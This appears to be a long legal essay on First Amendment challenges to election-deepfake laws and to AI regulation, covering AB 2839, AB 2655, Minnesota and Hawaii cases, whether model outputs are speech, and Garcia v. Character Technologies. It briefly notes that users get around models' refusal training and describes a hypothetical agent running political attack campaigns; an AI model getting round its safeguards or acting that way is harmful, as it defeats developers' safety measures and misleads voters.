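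Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked nearly all of AB 2839 on October 2, 2024. In his *Order Granting Plaintiff’s Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024), he wrote that the law was so broad that it might cover AI-generated estimates of voter turnout. He held that the parody label was compelled speech and noted that it would have filled the whole frame of Kohls's video. He left in place only a rule for audio, which required a spoken notice at the start, at the end and every two minutes. California did not appeal.

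The satirical site The Babylon Bee and another content creator, Kelly Chang Rickert, later joined the case, and Mendez ruled for all three plaintiffs in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California on August 29, 2025. The *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) rests heavily on viewpoint discrimination, because AB 2839 punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one. The law also treated candidates and broadcasters more leniently than it treated people like Kohls.

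The viewpoint finding also helped the plaintiffs bring a facial challenge under *Moody*. California argued that the law could survive the challenge because it had enough valid applications, such as to fraud and defamation. Mendez replied that a law that discriminates by viewpoint does so every time the state applies it, so its valid applications cannot save it. Challengers to a deepfake law may therefore avoid the long factual inquiry that has delayed the Florida and Texas social media cases.

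California also argued that the law did not cover the plaintiffs' humor, because parody is not presented as authentic. But the state had told Mendez in 2024 that a voter could have thought the Harris video was real. When he asked at the 2025 hearing whether the law covered that video, the state's lawyer took no position. Mendez treated this as evidence that the law was too vague. He also thought nobody could reliably say what harms a candidate's prospects. A fake clip of a candidate calling for open borders might offend some voters and please others.

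The judge struck down the parody label again, writing that it "would kill the joke." He had previously left the audio rule in place, but this time he struck it down too because it singled out candidates who portray themselves.

The final injunction stops the attorney general and the secretary of state from enforcing AB 2839 against the three plaintiffs. It does not protect other people who post deepfakes, and it does not bind the private citizens whom the law allows to sue.

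### California's takedown law

AB 2655 required platforms with at least a million California users to let people report deceptive election content, answer each report within 36 hours, and label the content the law covered or remove it within 72 hours. Candidates and officials who disagreed with a platform's decision could ask a court to order a different one.

Mendez ruled against this law from the bench on August 5, 2025. *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) recounts his reasoning that deciding whether to remove a post is a publisher's decision and adding a label is similar to editing. The state was therefore holding platforms liable as publishers of other people's content, which Section 230 forbids. Mendez also agreed that platforms could not be expected to know what every politician had really said. The law covered at least 866 candidates in the 2026 elections, as well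 as elected officials, who may number several hundred thousand nationwide.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) protects only X and Rumble, and leaves their First Amendment claims undecided. To avoid a ruling on the content creators' own constitutional claims against AB 2655, California agreed not to enforce the law against any online service, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. This gave companies that never sued protection that *CASA* makes it hard for a judge to order. But the court's *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (2025) ends the agreement if an appeals court vacates the judgment.

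California appealed in September 2025, and the Ninth Circuit briefs concern only AB 2655. According to X, the state argues that the law does not treat platforms as publishers because it gives them no choice about what to remove. That argument seems weak, since a state that dictates what a publisher must take down is still regulating publication. California also says that platforms need not search for deepfakes and are liable only for disobeying a statute. X replies that nearly any state law could escape Section 230 on that theory.

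In its *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026), Alliance Defending Freedom asks the court to also hold that AB 2655 violates the First Amendment. The legal ground matters because Congress could amend Section 230 to let states pass takedown rules again, but it could not override a First Amendment ruling.

### Minnesota's criminal ban

In 2023, Minnesota made it a crime to share a deepfake before an election without the depicted person's consent and with the intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. The deepfake must be realistic enough that a reasonable person would believe it, and the person sharing it must know that it is a deepfake or recklessly disregard the possibility. The usual maximum penalty is 90 days in jail and a $1,000 fine, but aggravated cases can bring up to five years and $10,000. Under a 2024 amendment, a state or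 local candidate convicted of the crime also forfeits the nomination or office.

Kohls also challenged this law, with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator who had reposted Musk's copy of the Harris video. Judge Provinzino denied them a preliminary injunction in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), and the Eighth Circuit affirmed on February 9, 2026. Franson had standing but had waited 16 months to sue over a law she had voted for.

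Both courts found that Kohls had no standing because he labels his videos as parody. They reasoned that the law does not cover his work, since a reasonable viewer would not believe a labeled parody. Kohls also claimed that fear of the law would stop other people from sharing his videos. The appeals court noted that users had reposted the Harris video more than 240,000 times and that he had no evidence that anyone had held back from sharing, according to the opinion extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026).

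This reading protects Kohls better than the people who repost his video. The label was in the video's title and description, and it disappeared when Musk shared the clip. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026), asking the full court to rehear the case, objected that the statute depends on how realistic a video is and has no exception for a title that includes the word "parody." Minnesota's lawyers argued that the Harris video was too implausible to fool anyone even without a label, while California's had said that voters might believe it. If two attorneys general's offices can disagree about the most famous example, an ordinary user cannot be very sure what is legal to repost.

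The Eighth Circuit denied rehearing. It had not decided whether the law is constitutional, although the plaintiffs' lawyer had asked for "guidance" on that question. Kohls can offer new evidence of standing, and Franson can still seek a permanent injunction despite her delay. According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), the trial court is holding the case for possible coordination with X's suit.

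X's suit has also stalled over standing. In 2025 the court paused X's constitutional claims during the Kohls appeal but let its Section 230 claim proceed, according to Internet Cases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). That December, Provinzino denied X an early ruling in its favor because it had not shown that the law could harm it, as Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison* reported. The statute punishes people who share deepfakes with a guilty state of mind, and she thought X was unlikely to have one, according to FindLaw. The ruling may reassure X, but another judge or a prosecutor could read the statute differently.

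Minnesota therefore began the 2026 election season with an enforceable ban. The state's success so far is little evidence that the ban is valid. If Provinzino reaches the merits, she will have to address *281 Care Committee*, which binds her court. Minnesota can argue that its deepfake law is narrower than the law in that case because it covers only convincing fakes made by technical means.

### Hawaii

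Hawaii's Act 191, passed in 2024, applied to anyone who distributed "materially deceptive media" in reckless disregard of the risk of harming a candidate or changing how people vote. The Babylon Bee sued again, joined by Dawn O'Brien. In *The Babylon Bee, LLC v. Lopez* (2026), Judge Shanlyn Park of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii held the law unconstitutional on January 30, 2026. She found that it "discriminates based on content and speaker" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2026).

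Hawaii's law was probably easier to challenge than California's AB 2839 because it required only recklessness, while AB 2839 required knowledge and malice. Changing how people vote is also a poor test for harmful speech, since nearly all campaign speech aims to do that. The Ninth Circuit hears appeals from both states, so it could settle the First Amendment question for both if it reaches that question in the AB 2655 appeal.

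### The states' best arguments

The states' best legal argument is that a deceptive deepfake resembles fraud or defamation, which they may already punish. Mendez answered that AB 2839 covered much more. Fraud requires that someone relied on a lie and was harmed by it, and defamation law compensates the person whose reputation a lie damaged. AB 2839 required only likely harm and let any viewer sue. The privacy group EPIC, which supported California, compared AB 2839 to bans on impersonating officials but conceded that it was broader.

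Mendez went too far in his 2024 order when he cited *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) for the idea that the Constitution protects even deliberate lies about the government. *Sullivan* bars suits for libeling the government itself, but it lets an official recover for a defamatory statement about that official if the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. A convincing fake of a candidate confessing to bribery could meet that test. A law that let only the candidate sue, and only over such fakes, would be much easier to defend.

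The states also argue that a lie just before a vote leaves no time for a reply. Two days before New Hampshire's 2024 presidential primary, a robocall in Joe Biden's voice urged Democrats not to vote. Days before an election in Slovakia, a fake recording seemed to capture a candidate boasting of having rigged it. Mendez relied on Louis Brandeis's 1927 statement that the remedy for falsehood is more speech, but Brandeis attached a condition, "if there be time." The states' argument fits that condition well, but AB 2839 applied for four months before an election, which is usually long enough to expose a fake. A ban limited to the last few days would match the danger better, though it would not protect people who vote early by mail.

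California's expert added that counter-speech often fails even when there is time to respond, because political deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for governments to correct. The plaintiffs' expert pointed to Community Notes, which lets X users add corrections to posts, and to the chatbot Grok. Mendez accepted that deepfakes can mislead voters and that California had a compelling interest in preventing this. But strict scrutiny required the state to prove that less restrictive methods would fail, and he found that it had not. A state with better evidence might do better in court, since the fact that correction tools exist does not show that they work the night before an election.

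Minnesota tried to supply such evidence with two expert declarations. One, by Jeff Hancock, a professor who studies deception, cited a nonexistent article that ChatGPT had generated, so Judge Provinzino excluded the whole declaration.

### Narrower laws

Mendez suggested several ways to narrow AB 2839. California could punish false speech that actually intimidates voters or interferes with voting, or false statements about when, where and how to vote. The Supreme Court said in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018) that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting procedures. Statements about voting procedures are also easier to check than claims about a candidate's character, so officials have less room to favor their own side.

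Other states, including Florida and Wisconsin, require labels on certain paid political ads made with AI. California's AB 2355, which Newsom signed on the same day as the other two laws, similarly requires political committees to disclose that AI generated or substantially altered an ad. Kohls did not challenge it. These rules are easier to defend than the parody label because the Supreme Court has upheld disclaimers on campaign ads, and a short notice doesn't ruin an ordinary ad the way it ruins a joke. They could still be struck down, because although Mendez wrote in 2024 that a narrow enough label might be valid, he said in 2025 that strict scrutiny applies even to transparency rules if they compel noncommercial speech.

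Defamation and privacy suits also remain available, and federal limits on robocalls still apply. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that those limits cover AI-generated voices, so a caller generally needs the recipient's consent whether or not the message is true. The commission later fined the political consultant behind the fake Biden call $6 million for disguising the number it came from. A New Hampshire jury acquitted the consultant of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate.

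## Whether code and AI model outputs are speech

Nobody in the election-deepfake cases disputed that speech was involved, because a person made and posted the Harris parody. An AI developer that challenges a safety rule may first have to show that the rule restricts speech. The rule might limit a model's answers to users, its actions on their computers, or who may have its weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model responds). The developer will almost certainly lose if a court decides that the rule regulates conduct, but will probably win if the court treats the rule as content-based and applies strict scrutiny. No federal appeals court seems to have decided whether a language model's output is speech, so both sides argue from older cases about software.

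### The encryption and DVD cases

In the 1990s the federal government controlled exports of strong encryption software much as it controlled exports of weapons. Exporters needed a license, and officials counted posting the software on the internet as exporting it. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, had invented an encryption method called Snuffle. He wanted to publish its source code, the form of a program that people write and read, so that other cryptographers could discuss it.

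In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held 2–1 that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. Judge Betty Fletcher reasoned that cryptographers express ideas in source code much as mathematicians do in equations. The rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion and gave applicants no prompt review by a court. The government argued that code is different because it makes a machine work. Fletcher answered that computers would soon obey spoken commands too, and those commands would still be speech. The dissenting judge saw encryption code mainly as a tool. A few months later, the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion and agreed to rehear the case with more judges, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. The opinion therefore binds no court, though lawyers still cite its reasoning.

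Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, wanted to post encryption programs for his course on computers and the law. Officials told him that he could export a chapter of his textbook on paper but needed a license to export it electronically. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. It also held that the government may regulate code for what it does if the regulation survives intermediate scrutiny. The court sent the case back for the trial judge to apply that test to the export rules, which the government had since relaxed.

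The government's side won outright in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). The hacker magazine *2600* had posted DeCSS, a program that unlocks the copy protection on DVDs, online. Film studios sued the magazine's publisher, Eric Corley, under a federal law against distributing such tools. The Second Circuit agreed that a program can be speech, because a programmer can read it and learn from it, but upheld an order that forbade Corley to post DeCSS or link to it. Judge Jon Newman reasoned that the law was content-neutral because it targeted the program's ability to unlock a disc, regardless of what a reader might learn from the code, and that it passed intermediate scrutiny.

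Newman also explained that function matters so much for code because a program can act at once, with hardly any human decision, whereas a recipe does nothing until a person reads it and decides to follow it. States can use that reasoning against AI systems that act on their own. It helps them less when a chatbot explains how to make something, because a person still has to act on the explanation, as with a recipe.

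### Data after *Sorrell*

AI developers also rely on *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), which concerned records of what doctors prescribe. Data companies bought these records from pharmacies and leased reports on them to drug companies, whose salespeople tailored their pitches to each doctor. Vermont barred pharmacies from selling the records for marketing, and drug companies from using them to market drugs, unless the doctor consented. The Supreme Court struck the law down 6–3. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that creating and sharing information is speech, and he saw a strong argument that the prescription records were speech too.

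Justice Kennedy's majority opinion in *Sorrell* left open whether all data is speech, though lawyers sometimes cite the case as if it had settled the question. He didn't need to decide because Vermont's law failed anyway. The law let researchers use the same records it kept from marketers, so it discriminated by speaker and by the content of their speech. Kennedy also wrote that a law aimed at commerce or conduct may burden speech incidentally. A ban on racial discrimination in hiring, for example, can force an employer to take down a sign that says "White Applicants Only." A general privacy law that limits everyone's use of medical records should therefore be safer than one that stops only AI companies from learning from them.

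### Training, weights, output and actions

An AI system has several parts, and a rule can aim at the function or the expression of each.

| Part | A rule aimed mainly at function | A rule aimed mainly at expression |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Limit the computing power a company may use | Forbid training on articles that take one side of a political dispute |
| Weights | Require protection against theft | Forbid publishing them because of what researchers could learn |
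| Output to a user | Require the service to check users' ages | Forbid answers on a named subject |
| Decisions and actions | Forbid software to reject job applicants because of age | Forbid an agent to post political messages |

Training a model means running huge amounts of text or other data through it and adjusting its weights. A limit on computing power regulates that process regardless of the data's content, much as a building code regulates a newspaper's printing plant. Rules about the data itself come closer to regulating speech. To defend such rules, states can cite *Zemel v. Rusk* (1965), in which the Supreme Court let the government refuse to clear a citizen for travel to Cuba even though he wanted to learn about conditions there. The Court reasoned that the right to speak does not include an unlimited right to gather information. But a developer mostly gathers what other people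 have already written. If a state barred models from learning from published virology papers, a judge would have to take *Sorrell* seriously.

*AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) goes further and treats a company's choice of training data as editorial control, along with the goals it sets for its model and the guardrails it adds. Barthold writes for TechFreedom, a think tank that usually opposes technology regulation. The claim is plausible for guardrails, which a company writes to keep certain content out of its product. It is much less plausible for training data when a company trains on nearly all the text it can get.

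Model weights do not fit the code cases well. The law professor Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, calls them "code" for convenience but stresses two differences from ordinary software: no human wrote them, and they are too complex for any human to interpret. Nobody can read several hundred billion numbers the way other cryptographers could read Bernstein's Snuffle. Researchers still study weights to learn how models work, and a scientist who publishes them is sharing something with colleagues, which may be expressive enough to trigger intermediate scrutiny. A state would then defend its rule as the studios argued in *Corley*, by pointing to what anyone could do with the weights. A rule requiring official permission before publication would be harder to defend because it would resemble the licensing in *Bernstein*.

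In January 2025 the Commerce Department extended export controls to the weights of the most powerful closed AI models, though not to weights that anyone could download. A challenge to the rule could have tested whether model weights are speech, but the department announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, and no court ruled on it.

Automated decisions and actions are the easiest AI outputs for a state to regulate. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), the Second Circuit considered a program that told users when to buy and sell currency futures, and that its sellers marketed as something to obey without thinking. The court held that instructions used this way get no protection as speech, because they produce action "without the intercession of the mind or the will of the recipient." When an AI agent trades, deletes files or opens a valve, there isn't even a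 human following instructions. Laws against discrimination already apply to software because of the decisions it makes. *AI Regulation Report* (Chelle and Ahmad, 2026) cites a federal suit against iTutorGroup over automated hiring, which ended with a payment and mandatory reforms.

But some agents act by speaking. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* contains a thought experiment about the inventor Stephen Thaler, who has fought in court over copyright for pictures made by his "Creativity Machine." Suppose he tells the machine to take down every politician who wants to regulate AI. The machine then writes thousands of attack messages, chooses their recipients and tests which messages spread best. A state that bans autonomous AI electioneering could not rely much on *Vartuli*, because voters read the messages and make up their own minds. Thaler chose the goal but none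 of the words, and it is unclear how much of the resulting speech is his.

The same uncertainty affects ordinary chatbot answers. The philosophy chapter *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) considers whether the rights at stake belong to the AI, the user or the developer. Almost no one argues in court that the AI has rights of its own, but a company can argue that the output is the company's speech or the user's, or that users have a right to receive it.

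### Output as the developer's speech

*Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (Volokh, Lemley and Henderson, 2023) argues for protection by all three routes, beginning with the developer. A company chooses which sources its model learns from and uses human feedback to change the answers. It does this to give users the most reliable answers it can, much as a publisher hires reporters to produce reliable news. Some developers also give a model a written "constitution" of instructions on how to respond.

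Volokh and colleagues have doubts about the developer's claim to First Amendment protection. Companies do many things that affect what they say, including firing people, and the First Amendment cannot protect all of them. A chatbot also produces much that nobody at the company intended or imagined. Dan Burk, another scholar, compares AI text to a pattern in the clouds, which people may find meaningful although nobody meant anything by it. Volokh and colleagues think the comparison goes too far, since companies build these models to produce text that people will understand. But they still consider the developer's claim a difficult one and prefer to rest their case on users' rights.

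Salib, who teaches law and advises the Center for AI Safety, completely rejects the developer's claim. He starts from *Brown*, a case the industry likes, which protected video games because they communicate ideas. In the game *Papers, Please*, the player is a border guard in a totalitarian state. Its designer had a message about how ordinary people come to do evil and made sure the game conveyed it, even in the parts that the software varies at random. A Twitter bot that endlessly repeats one slogan also conveys its maker's message, but a bot that reposts tweets at random does not.

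A company that builds a general chatbot wants it to discuss practically anything. ChatGPT can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, but Salib doubts that any OpenAI engineer has a message to convey on that subject. When he used Anthropic's Claude, it named Paul as its favorite Beatle. Even if the company's engineers all preferred George, they would have no reason to think the product had failed. Salib considers a match between an answer and its maker's views a coincidence, like a stopped clock being right twice a day. He also argues that a developer could not easily make a model stick to a message, even deliberately. Feedback from human raters can give a model broad values, such as Buddhist ones, but a Buddhist chatbot would still have to discuss subjects such as the weather and the Beatles.

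This is a good argument about most answers, but it requires a more specific message than the Supreme Court does. In *Hurley*, the Court let the organizers of a Boston parade exclude a group even though they had no very clear message. A company that trains its chatbot to refuse racist jokes makes a similar choice. But the organizers knew which groups had applied, while a developer does not see an answer before the user does. Courts might reasonably protect the company's rules for its model without treating every sentence the model produces as the company's own.

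That would help developers less than it first seems. A state that ordered a chatbot to praise the governor would override the company's choices. But companies have usually already told their models to refuse requests for instructions for making nerve gas, so a company would have trouble identifying any message of its own that a state ban on those instructions suppressed.

A company that claims an AI model's answer as its own speech will find it harder to tell a jury that the model produced the answer by itself. California has already passed a law, AB 316, that bars companies from using an "autonomous AI" defense, according to White & Case's *AI meets the gavel*. Such a company also gives up any defense under Section 230.

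### Output as the user's speech

People use chatbots to draft letters, fill gaps in articles and summarize research. Volokh and colleagues compare this to using a camera. Several appeals courts have held that people have a right to record the police in public. A person recording with a phone isn't saying anything at that moment, but may use the recording in later speech. On this view, a state cannot freely restrict AI writing tools, just as it cannot freely restrict printing presses.

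Courts already treat AI output as speech when a person adopts and publishes it. Judge Mendez did not question that Christopher Kohls's video was Kohls's speech, even though software had produced the voice. The Minnesota suit over nudification raises a harder question because the law stops the tool from making the picture.

Salib's objection concerns the ordinary exchange in which a user asks a question and gets an answer. The user wants something new, and the answer is no more the user's speech than a librarian's answer would be. Salib accepts that AI can be a tool for making speech, which would give it some protection under more lenient tests such as intermediate scrutiny. His view seems right for a person who asks how a toxin works and does nothing with the answer. It is harder to apply to a novelist who rewrites a scene with a chatbot forty times, and a legislature can't easily write separate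 rules for the two.

### The listener's right to receive it

Volokh and colleagues think the best argument for protecting AI output rests on the rights of its audience. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the post office was holding mail from abroad that it considered communist propaganda until the addressee sent in a card asking for it. The Supreme Court ruled for the addressees without asking whether a foreign government had any right to speak to Americans. The Court has also relied partly on listeners' interests in protecting advertising and corporate speech. Several courts have held that the dead have no constitutional rights, but a state still could not ban Machiavelli's books. If readers have a right to receive words from all these sources, they arguably have a right to receive a chatbot's words too.

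Volokh and colleagues imagine a state law that restricts what AI may say about abortion, climate change or the government's failings. Such a law would keep people from seeing arguments that might change their votes, whether or not the software meant anything by them.

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) treats the listener's right as perhaps the most compelling argument for protection but adds that there must also be an intention to communicate, since hearing a tree fall in the forest does not make the crash speech. Lawfare describes three versions of a similar "no-speech position": Salib's, one by David Atkinson, Jena Hwang and Jacob Morrison based on communicative intent, and one by Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy based on "speech certainty." Speech certainty, as Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI Have Speech Rights* explains, means that something is speech only if the speaker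 knows what he said when he said it. Austin and Levy conclude that the output of a program trained through gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a model's weights, never qualifies.

That conclusion is probably too broad. Large platforms use trained models to find and remove posts that break their rules, and nobody at the company knows in advance which posts those will be. Five justices in *Moody* still treated the resulting feeds as expression. The tree is also a weak comparison, because an answer about abortion, whatever produced it, contains an argument that a listener could accept or reject, and a crash does not.

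Salib does not deny that listeners have rights. He thinks a chatbot resembles a foreigner abroad, who has no First Amendment rights but whom Americans may have an interest in hearing. He would have courts protect that interest with weaker tests than they apply for a protected speaker. He can cite *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which American professors wanted to hear a Belgian Marxist whom the government had kept out of the country. The Supreme Court acknowledged their right to hear him but ruled against them, because it accepted the government's stated reason for excluding him without weighing it against that right.

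*Mandel* is an immigration case, and courts defer to the government on immigration more than on almost any other subject. *Lamont* is closer to a law about chatbots because it concerned written material that people wanted to read at home. Salib also relies on *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986), which applied a test like intermediate scrutiny to zoning for adult cinemas. The zoning law referred to what the films showed, but it was aimed at effects on the neighborhood such as crime. Courts have seldom extended that reasoning beyond adult businesses. A judge who accepts the listener's right may therefore apply strict scrutiny to a ban on particular answers.

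The choice of test matters because a safety rule may need a margin of error. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users find ways around the training. Salib argues that a rule against instructions for the nerve agent VX would also need to penalize a model that explains how to make tear gas or rat poison, since users might get the VX recipe from a model that does this freely. Under strict scrutiny, a judge might uphold the part about VX and strike down the rest as too broad. The test for speech that encourages violence or lawbreaking, from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), would also fit such a rule poorly because it requires both intent and imminent harm. A chatbot has no clear intent, and a safety rule is meant to act before harm is imminent.

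*First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* (Volokh, 2024) points out that AI companies could still be liable for some dangerous answers even if the First Amendment protects AI outputs, because established exceptions such as defamation would still apply. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the Fourth Circuit let the families of three murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But the publisher had conceded, for purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals, which an AI company is unlikely to do.

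### What judges have said

The Supreme Court has addressed these questions only briefly. In *Moody*, Justice Kagan did not address feeds that respond only to how users behave online, without regard to the platform's own standards. Justice Alito noted that even the people who build AI models may not understand why the models decide as they do, and asked whether such decisions are as expressive as human ones.

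Justice Barrett reasoned that if people at a platform write an algorithm to remove posts supporting a certain position, the algorithm carries out their own choice. She was not sure that any human being makes an expressive choice if they instead "hand the reins to an AI tool," asking it to remove whatever is hateful, and a large language model works out what "hateful" means. She did not answer the question, and no other justice joined her opinion.

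Ten months later, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida relied on that passage in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025). Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. She sued the company for negligence and product defects, among other claims. The company argued that the First Amendment barred the whole case because its users had a right to receive the chatbots' output.

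Judge Anne Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights. She compared it to a beer vendor whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a law on behalf of young male customers. Judge Clay later took a narrower view of whether NetChoice could assert the rights of child users in Ohio. In a footnote, Conway rejected the idea that the chatbot had rights of its own, citing an Eleventh Circuit case about a talking cat.

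But Conway was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech at that stage. The company had compared its chatbots to video game characters and to people on social media without explaining, she said, what made them alike. In her view, the company had to show that the output was expressive, as games and edited feeds are, and it had not said why words strung together by a language model are speech. She thought the output looked more like that of Barrett's AI tool than that of the algorithm that carries out a human choice.

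Conway's use of Barrett's opinion is open to criticism because Barrett was asking whether a platform had expressed itself, which matters if the platform claims the speech as its own. Character Technologies instead relied on its users' right to receive words, and in *Lamont* the Court protected readers without examining the sender's rights. Conway answered that there must first be speech for the users to receive. *Lamont* does not settle that point, because a foreign government's pamphlet was plainly somebody's speech and the Court did not have to consider words with no human author.

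Conway also held that the app was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims concerned its design rather than the ideas in it. Garcia complained that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content, and made its characters stutter and say "Uhm" like people. If other courts also separate design from ideas, plaintiffs could sue over much of what chatbots do, and legislatures could regulate it, even where the chatbots' words are protected. But design and ideas are hard to separate completely, because an instruction to a chatbot to sound human takes effect only through its words.

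Free speech groups wanted an appeals court to decide the issue. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) urged Conway to let the Eleventh Circuit review her ruling early. She declined, according to EFF. The parties then agreed to settle, although Chelle and Ahmad reported in April 2026 that the settlement was not yet final. The ruling does not bind other judges, and Conway wrote it before there was any evidence in the case.

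The law firm Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment* contrasts *Garcia* with a Georgia ruling that suggested chatbot output could be expressive. The ruling seems to be *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a state trial court decided two days before *Garcia*. ChatGPT had produced a false accusation about a radio host, Mark Walters. The court ruled for OpenAI, holding that no reasonable reader would have taken the output as a statement of fact, given the product's many disclaimers. It also found neither negligence nor actual malice, the *Sullivan* standard of knowing or reckless falsehood. The Supreme Court created that standard to protect speech, so a court that applies it to ChatGPT is treating the output much like speech. But the judge could have ruled for OpenAI without any constitutional argument, so *Walters* is weak support for developers.

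More rulings should come from damages suits. A widow whose husband died in the shooting at Florida State University says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that she has told a federal court the First Amendment doesn't protect the company. In xAI's case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota has paused the state's motion to dismiss during the appeal, so it has not decided whether generated images are speech. Newer state laws will raise the same question about text. White & Case lists statutes in California, Washington and Oregon that require chatbot operators to prevent output that could prompt suicidal thoughts. Because those laws regulate answers directly, a court could not easily treat them as rules about product design.

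Judge Davila's order on California's feeds suggests one way a court might handle such a law. He treated a platform's rules about bad posts as expression, but not its predictions of what a user will like. A chatbot has both, since companies train it to follow their rules and to give answers that people rate highly. If judges separate the two, the company's rules about what its model must refuse would have the best claim to protection. Those are also the rules a safety law is most likely to dictate.

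### The *Lochner* objection

Many critics of these speech claims worry less about machines than about judges' power to strike down economic regulation. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court struck down a law limiting bakers to 60 hours of work a week because it interfered with their freedom of contract. For about three decades, the Court used the same theory to void laws on wages, hours and prices. It gave up the theory in 1937, and judges have since upheld nearly all economic regulation under rational basis review.

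The critics fear that companies will use free speech to defeat economic regulation, as they once used freedom of contract. Most businesses rely on information, so if handling data is speech, a company can attack a privacy law, a lending rule or a drug safety rule as censorship. Stephen Breyer warned in his *Sorrell* dissent that the decision "reawakens *Lochner*'s pre-New Deal threat" of judges overruling legislatures on ordinary economic questions. AI makes the worry more serious because it turns many services into text, even when the underlying act is the same, as when a bank denies a loan through a chatbot. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor whom Salib cites, thinks courts applying existing doctrine without reflection would probably protect AI output, and he takes this as a reason to rethink the doctrine.

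In *Sorrell*, Kennedy answered the comparison to *Lochner* by quoting the line from that case's dissent that the Constitution does not enact the economic theories of Herbert Spencer, and adding, "It does enact the First Amendment." Unlike freedom of contract, which judges largely invented, freedom of speech is in the Constitution's text. This answer is sound, but it assumes that the regulated activity is speech, which the critics dispute.

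Civil-liberties groups have a more practical reply. FIRE argues that if AI output is not speech, the government will have almost limitless power over what AI may say. People increasingly get information from chatbots, so an official who controlled the answers could shape public opinion without censoring newspapers. Barthold describes alarm about AI as the latest in a long line of panics over new ways to communicate. EFF accepts that states can regulate chatbots and remedy the harms they cause, if the rules fit the harm and do not unduly burden speech.

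The reply is convincing for politics and much less so for loan decisions or laboratory protocols. The code cases also suggest that the government can still regulate code that counts as speech. In *Corley*, the court treated code as speech but still barred Corley from posting DeCSS. The government won because the law applied regardless of what a reader could learn from the program. But a rule against AI answers about nerve agents depends on what the answers say, so treating output as speech would limit states more than treating code as speech has.

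Some scholars would make protection depend on the facts of each case. In *A Free Speech Dilemma*, Mwafulirwa (2026) proposes that courts ask how much of the training data came from humans, whether anyone can trace an output to a human source, and how far the user's prompt shaped the result. Mwafulirwa thinks today's chatbots would still qualify for protection. The approach is fair to both sides, but it requires discovery and experts, which a judge does not have when a company asks for an injunction a week before a law takes effect.

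Salib's weaker tests would give states more room to regulate AI output, which raises the fear that a legislature would silence chatbots on abortion. Existing law offers some protection. In *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), the Supreme Court held that even when the government may ban a whole category of speech, it may not ban only the part that expresses views it dislikes. A court could apply the same limit to AI output. A state could then forbid recipes for nerve gas and some related chemistry, but could not require a chatbot to favor one side of a political argument.

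## Suits against laws that compel disclosure

A disclosure law requires a company's own employees to write a report, so a developer that challenges the law does not have to argue that a chatbot's answers are speech. The two sides argue mainly about which First Amendment test applies, and the answer depends on what the law requires the company to say.

A law can violate the First Amendment even if it compels people to state only facts. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court considered a North Carolina law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of their past collections had reached charities. Although the figure was accurate and many donors would have wanted it, the Court struck down the requirement because forcing people to say something they would have left out changes the content of their speech.

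If courts took that approach to every compelled fact, they would endanger the laws that require nutrition labels and stock prospectuses. They mostly avoid this by treating such statements as commercial speech, which receives less First Amendment protection.

### Which test applies

A judge usually works through these questions in order:

1. Is the compelled statement commercial speech? An advertisement is the standard example. If the statement is not commercial, the judge normally applies strict scrutiny.
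2. If it is commercial, is it purely factual and uncontroversial information about what the company sells? If so, the judge can apply the lenient *Zauderer* review.
3. If the statement is commercial but does not qualify for *Zauderer* review, does the law pass the *Central Hudson* test? The state must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary.

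In *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980), the Supreme Court struck down a New York rule that barred electric utilities from running advertisements promoting the use of electricity. The Court agreed that saving energy was a substantial interest and that the ban directly served it. But the Court found the ban broader than necessary because it also stopped utilities from promoting efficient equipment such as heat pumps.

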